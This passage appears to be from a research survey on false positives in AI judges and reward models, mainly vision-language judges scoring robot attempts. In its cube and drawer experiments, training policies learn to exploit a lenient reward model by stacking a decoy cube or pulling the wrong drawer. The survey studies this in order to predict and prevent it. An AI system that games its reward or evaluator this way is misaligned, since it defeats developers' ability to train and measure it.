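Luo and colleagues used those cubes to test whether they could predict an exploit in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so its score had to be compared with the score of a correct stack rather than that of an average attempt.

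Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common during training if a near-red decoy stood in that position, but not if the target did. In a third arrangement, the decoy stood in the higher-scoring position but was near-red in half of the attempts and blue in the rest. They predicted that the low scores for blue stacks would pull the policy towards the target's position whichever color the decoy was. They fixed each prediction before the training runs it covered.

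| Decoy and its position | Score, wrong stacks | Score, correct stacks | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red, favored | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red, other | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue, favored | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% | 0% |

(The 0.45 is calculated from the published averages for the two colors.) Training with the true outcome as the reward removed wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements. Training with Robometer also removed them in the two arrangements where no rise was predicted, and success there reached 88% and 84%. The same reward model, task and algorithm can produce a good policy or one that badly exploits the reward model, depending on where two cubes are placed.

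The prediction can serve as a check before training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. In the experiments, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It would also have raised a warning on real video of the starting policy's physical trials, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

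Luo and colleagues used the check to correctly predict the outcome of all nine studies in which they applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. This is good evidence for the idea, but the nine studies covered only two tasks and three starting policies, and eight used Robometer in some form.

Applying the check to a new task also requires knowing which behaviors the policy trades off against each other, because that determines the right comparison. In the second cube arrangement, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. A developer who compared them with that average, as is correct for the drawers, would have expected the exploit to spread, but it disappeared. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label.

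### Re-rendering the scene

If the check raises a warning, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a shorter run would only have made the increase smaller. Scoring each video under both instructions and subtracting the wrong-drawer score from the right-drawer score made the ranking worse, because Robometer scored successes even higher when the instruction named the wrong drawer, the upper one.

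The repair that worked changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the simulator restores the state at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the usual instruction. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm in the same place but the drawer in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed around 0.61.

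Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training with the simulator's measurement. In the cube arrangement that Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

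Two controls show that the benefit comes from moving the objects back. Rendering the frames again without moving anything left the exploit in place on both tasks. When training gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, success on the drawers fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that records every object's position. A robot that trains in the real world has neither the recorded state nor a way to redraw the scene. The method also targets only one kind of false positive. It leaves the named object where the robot left it, so a middle drawer that stops slightly short of fully open would look as convincing as before. Tasks that require moving an unnamed obstacle would probably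 need a different rule.

Another option is to train a reward model on labeled attempts. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts with known outcomes, including some by policies that had trained against a learned reward. Using it as the reward for the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's gave nearly the same result as the classifier alone, so the large reward model added nothing measurable on this task. But the classifier works only for this task, and on a real robot a person would have to label the attempts.

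## What reduces false positives, and at what cost?

A judge accepts fewer failures if it becomes stricter or better at telling failures from successes. Strictness is easy to increase, but a stricter judge usually rejects some real successes too. It is harder to improve the judge's ability to tell the two apart, and the attempts that worked mostly trained the judge on realistic failures or changed the information it was given.

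### Raising the threshold

A model that answers "yes" or "no" also assigns a probability to each answer, so a developer can accept an attempt only when the probability of "yes" is high. *VLAW* required a probability above 0.8 to accept a robot attempt. The table compares this rule with the model's direct answers on 40 attempts that people had labelled.

| | Direct answer: accepted | Direct answer: rejected | 0.8 threshold: accepted | 0.8 threshold: rejected |
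|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The false-positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, while the false-negative rate rose from 32% to 55%. The total number of errors hardly changed, from 15 to 14, but the share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%.

A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the directions of these changes are expected. The test measures the size of the tradeoff, which was six false positives removed for five successes lost. Forty attempts give only a rough estimate of this tradeoff. With 18 failures, a measured false-positive rate of 11% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 33%.

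*VLAW* could discard some successful attempts because most of its attempts came from a learned simulator, which easily produced 500 per task in each round. The policy then learned to imitate the accepted attempts. After two rounds, the average success rate on five real tasks had risen from 46% to 87%. But every run used the strict threshold, so it's unclear how much the threshold contributed to the gain.

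The trivia judges that Yue and Vance tested showed the same trade-off on text. A threshold may also need resetting for new data. Chen designed RoboJev to output calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the attempts it rates 80% likely to be successes should be successes. On unfamiliar robots, its probabilities were too low, which made the same cutoff stricter.

### Searching for a better instruction

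Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and put it on a peg, using a vision-language model's verdict at every step as the only reward. Reward rose during training, but the arm did not put the nut on the peg in any of five runs. The model often gave a reward of 1 while the arm was still picking up the nut.

Gumbsch and colleagues blame the high frequency of false positives. However, this detector rejected nearly every clip of the nut task, whether or not the task was finished, so the bigger problem may have been that the policy received almost no reward for finishing. Judging every step also let the policy collect the same false reward many times in one attempt. In the later experiments, the detector judged each attempt only once, at the end.

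Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better instruction before training starts:

1. A person provides a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task and ten for the physical robot, with labels showing when the task is complete.
2. The program cuts each demonstration off at every possible frame, so a 100-frame demonstration gives 100 labelled clips.
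3. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the detector misjudged. It then writes a new instruction.
4. The new instruction replaces the old one if it scores higher on the clips.

Each search repeats the last two steps 100 times. Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task and kept the best instruction, using this score:

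score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

This scoring strongly favors strictness. An instruction that led the detector to accept every finished clip and 1% of unfinished ones would score 1.00, the same as one that led it to reject everything. A search can get stuck on instructions that make the detector reject everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran several searches.

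The table shows error rates before and after the search. J is the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can in a bin | 26.1% → 0% | 0% → 31.2% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 99.4% → 85.1% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 100% → 58.7% | 0 → 0.41 |
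| Square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 93.3% | 0.32 → 0.07 |

On the can task, the share of successes recognized fell from 100% to 68.8% under a new instruction that required the can to be fully seated in a compartment and the gripper to have let go and stopped moving. On the nut and stick tasks, the detector had been rejecting nearly everything, and the new instructions helped it recognize more successes. Strictness mainly produced false negatives on the square nut task, where removing the last 1.4% of false positives lowered the share of successes recognized by 27 points.

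These figures come from the same demonstrations used in the search, so they probably make the result look better than it is. Each zero is the score of the best of about a thousand candidate instructions, tested on clips from only three videos. The clips also show only successful attempts cut short, not failed ones. Some instructions fit the recordings better than they fit the task. Two of the three instructions for closing a box required the robot to have lifted the box off the table, though policies trained with those two did about as well as policies trained with the third.

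The policies' true success rates are better evidence. On both the can and square nut tasks, policies trained with the new instruction succeeded more often than those trained with the original. On four other simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the result was close to that of training with the true reward.

A physical robot arm holding a lid had to place it on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the policy trained with the original instruction, and about the same as one trained with a hand-written success check. This was one task with three runs per reward, and the hand-written check measured the gripper's position, not the lid's.

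The improvement on the square nut is surprising because J fell from 0.32 to 0.07, and a lower J should slow learning if errors are random. The removed false positives may have been ones the policy could learn to exploit, which would make them more harmful than random errors at the same 1.4% rate. The training methods also started from demonstrations, so the policy didn't need frequent rewards to discover the task. A policy starting from scratch might learn nothing from a judge that rejects 93% of successes.

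### Longer reasoning and stricter prompts

Gumbsch and colleagues also tested other changes to their detector on two simulated tasks. Asking for written reasoning, adding an example of a successful attempt and supplying the full video each led to a worse policy than the default setup, which used five frames and a one-character answer. A model four times as large didn't help either. They suggest that longer inputs make the task harder for the model. They compared the policies' success rates rather than the detectors' errors, so it's unknown whether false positives rose.

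Reasoning also failed to help on a text task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2% and made their errors more alike.

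Liu and colleagues made small judges harder to exploit by training them to reason. But there is little evidence that prompting an existing judge to reason for longer reduces false positives.

Stricter wording in the judge's prompt tends to reduce false positives, but it can add more errors than it removes, as the longest prompt did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test on expert questions. It also doesn't always work, since the Gemini models that Schroeder and colleagues prompted to be conservative still often overrated a robot's progress.

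Wrong rejections are especially harmful when a robot waits for a verdict before continuing. *PLanAR* (2026) tested eight vision-language models on a real sorting robot. Each model handled every stage, from planning to checking. With GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max, the robot almost never succeeded, mainly because the models' checks were unreliable. A common error was reporting that the gripper was empty after a successful pick.

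Such errors add up over a long task. If a judge recognizes 68.8% of successes, as the can detector did after the search, and its errors are independent, a robot that performs six steps perfectly will pass all six checks only 11% of the time.

### Adding more judges

Suppose three judges vote, each accepting 95% of successes and 25% of failures. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 99% of successes and 16% of failures. Requiring all three to accept lowers these figures to 86% and 1.6%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, both rules give the same results as a single judge.

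Real panels fall in between. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × ρ)

The table applies it to panels from three studies. Judges chose the better of two answers in both *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The frontier models are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

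| Panel | ρ | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, sampled 5 times | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| 3 frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

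Asking the same model repeatedly barely improves accuracy. Juries of one, three and five samples from Qwen3-1.7B were right on 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of pairs. The pairs were deliberately difficult and a single sample was wrong on more than half of them, so five independent votes at the same accuracy would have been right less often, on about 43%. The example therefore shows that repeated votes change the verdict very little, but it doesn't show how much correlation between votes reduces accuracy.

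Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. The three frontier models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those pairs may be ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

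Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors less alike without improving its verdicts. The mixed panel of eleven had the highest effective number of judges in the table, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models. Debate between judges doesn't clearly help either. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% after debate, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

Voting did little for robot detectors as well. On contact-rich assembly, the three-model vote on *FailBench* scored only 0.55, as Navasardyan and colleagues report.

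Most of these results measure accuracy rather than leniency. A majority vote can't remove leniency that all the judges share. The minority veto that Jain and colleagues used counters it by rejecting work when only a few judges reject it. This amounts to a stricter threshold for acceptance, so it also rejects more good work.

### Training on failures and improving the evidence

Training a judge on realistic failures can make it better at telling success from failure, as well as stricter. When Sun and colleagues trained a judge of computer tasks, the false-positive rate fell by about twice as much as the false-negative rate rose. Training text judges on content-free negative examples nearly eliminated one known exploit. But the specialist robot detectors, which were also trained on failures, did no better than their base models on the broader *FailBench* data. It is therefore safer to collect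 training failures from the policy the judge will evaluate and the setting where it will be used.

*VLAW* trained both its detector and its simulator on the policy's own attempts. Before this training, the simulator's videos showed success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. Afterwards they did so for only one, but the number of successes shown as failures rose from two to four out of 30. Changing the judge could not have fixed the false successes, because even a perfect judge of the video would have accepted them.

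Better evidence can reduce false positives without making a judge stricter. In simulation, re-rendering the scene removed nearly all of the wrong-drawer exploit without reducing success, while cropping helped only slightly. More cameras help only if the detector combines their views. In one *FailBench* clip, grapes seem to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other angles show them on the table. Gemma received all three views but still accepted the attempt.

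Touch or sound might settle some of these cases. Four of the *FailBench* sources include force or audio recordings, but none of the tests used them.

### Which remedies suit a reward?

A remedy that improves a reward can make an evaluation score less accurate. Of *VLAW*'s 40 labelled attempts, 55% were successes. The model's direct answers would give a success rate of 57.5%, which is nearly right because false positives and false negatives almost cancel out. With the 0.8 threshold, the reported rate would be 30%.

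For an evaluation score, it is better to keep the judge as it is and correct the total, using error rates measured on a labelled sample:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the judge that accepts 95% of successes and 25% of failures, a reported success rate of 39% becomes (39 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 20%. The result depends heavily on the labels. If the false-positive rate estimated from the sample had been 30%, the corrected figure would be 14%. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, based on regression.

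Human labels remain the limiting factor. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model being evaluated. An evaluation that needs 400 human labels without a judge would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

Applying the same correction to a reward would rescale all verdicts alike, so a near miss that received the same reward as a success would still do so. Fixing the reward requires changing individual verdicts, especially on failures the policy could learn to repeat. The best methods for this are training the judge on the policy's own failures and giving it better evidence.

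A strict threshold or instruction can also work for a reward if the policy still earns rewards often enough to learn. BiMI, the game reward with a stricter threshold, helped in two games but not in the third. Strictness is most useful for filtering training data, where a wrongly rejected success can be replaced with another attempt, as long as the judge doesn't reject every example of some valid method.

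### What to measure before trusting a judge

The first step is to measure the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on labelled attempts by the system it will score, broken down by type of failure. These attempts should be separate from the ones used to choose the judge's threshold or instruction. A false-positive rate of zero means little in a small sample. With no false positives among 18 failures, the true rate could still be about 15%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures without a false positive.

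The next step is to check how stable the verdicts are when the evidence stays the same. For robots, this means rewording the instruction, and for pairs of answers, it means swapping their order and padding one of them with irrelevant text. If several judges vote, the correlation between their errors is worth measuring as well as their accuracy.

A program that counts unreadable verdicts as acceptances would create false positives however good the judge is, so the handling of these verdicts is also worth checking. In the debate experiment, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and the logs didn't record how often that happened.

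Developers who use a judge's scores as a reward should compare the average score of each type of failure with that of the attempts it would replace, as Luo and colleagues did for the drawers and cubes. They should then label a fresh sample at intervals during training, including attempts with high scores, because the policy may start to produce failures that were rare or absent in the original test.
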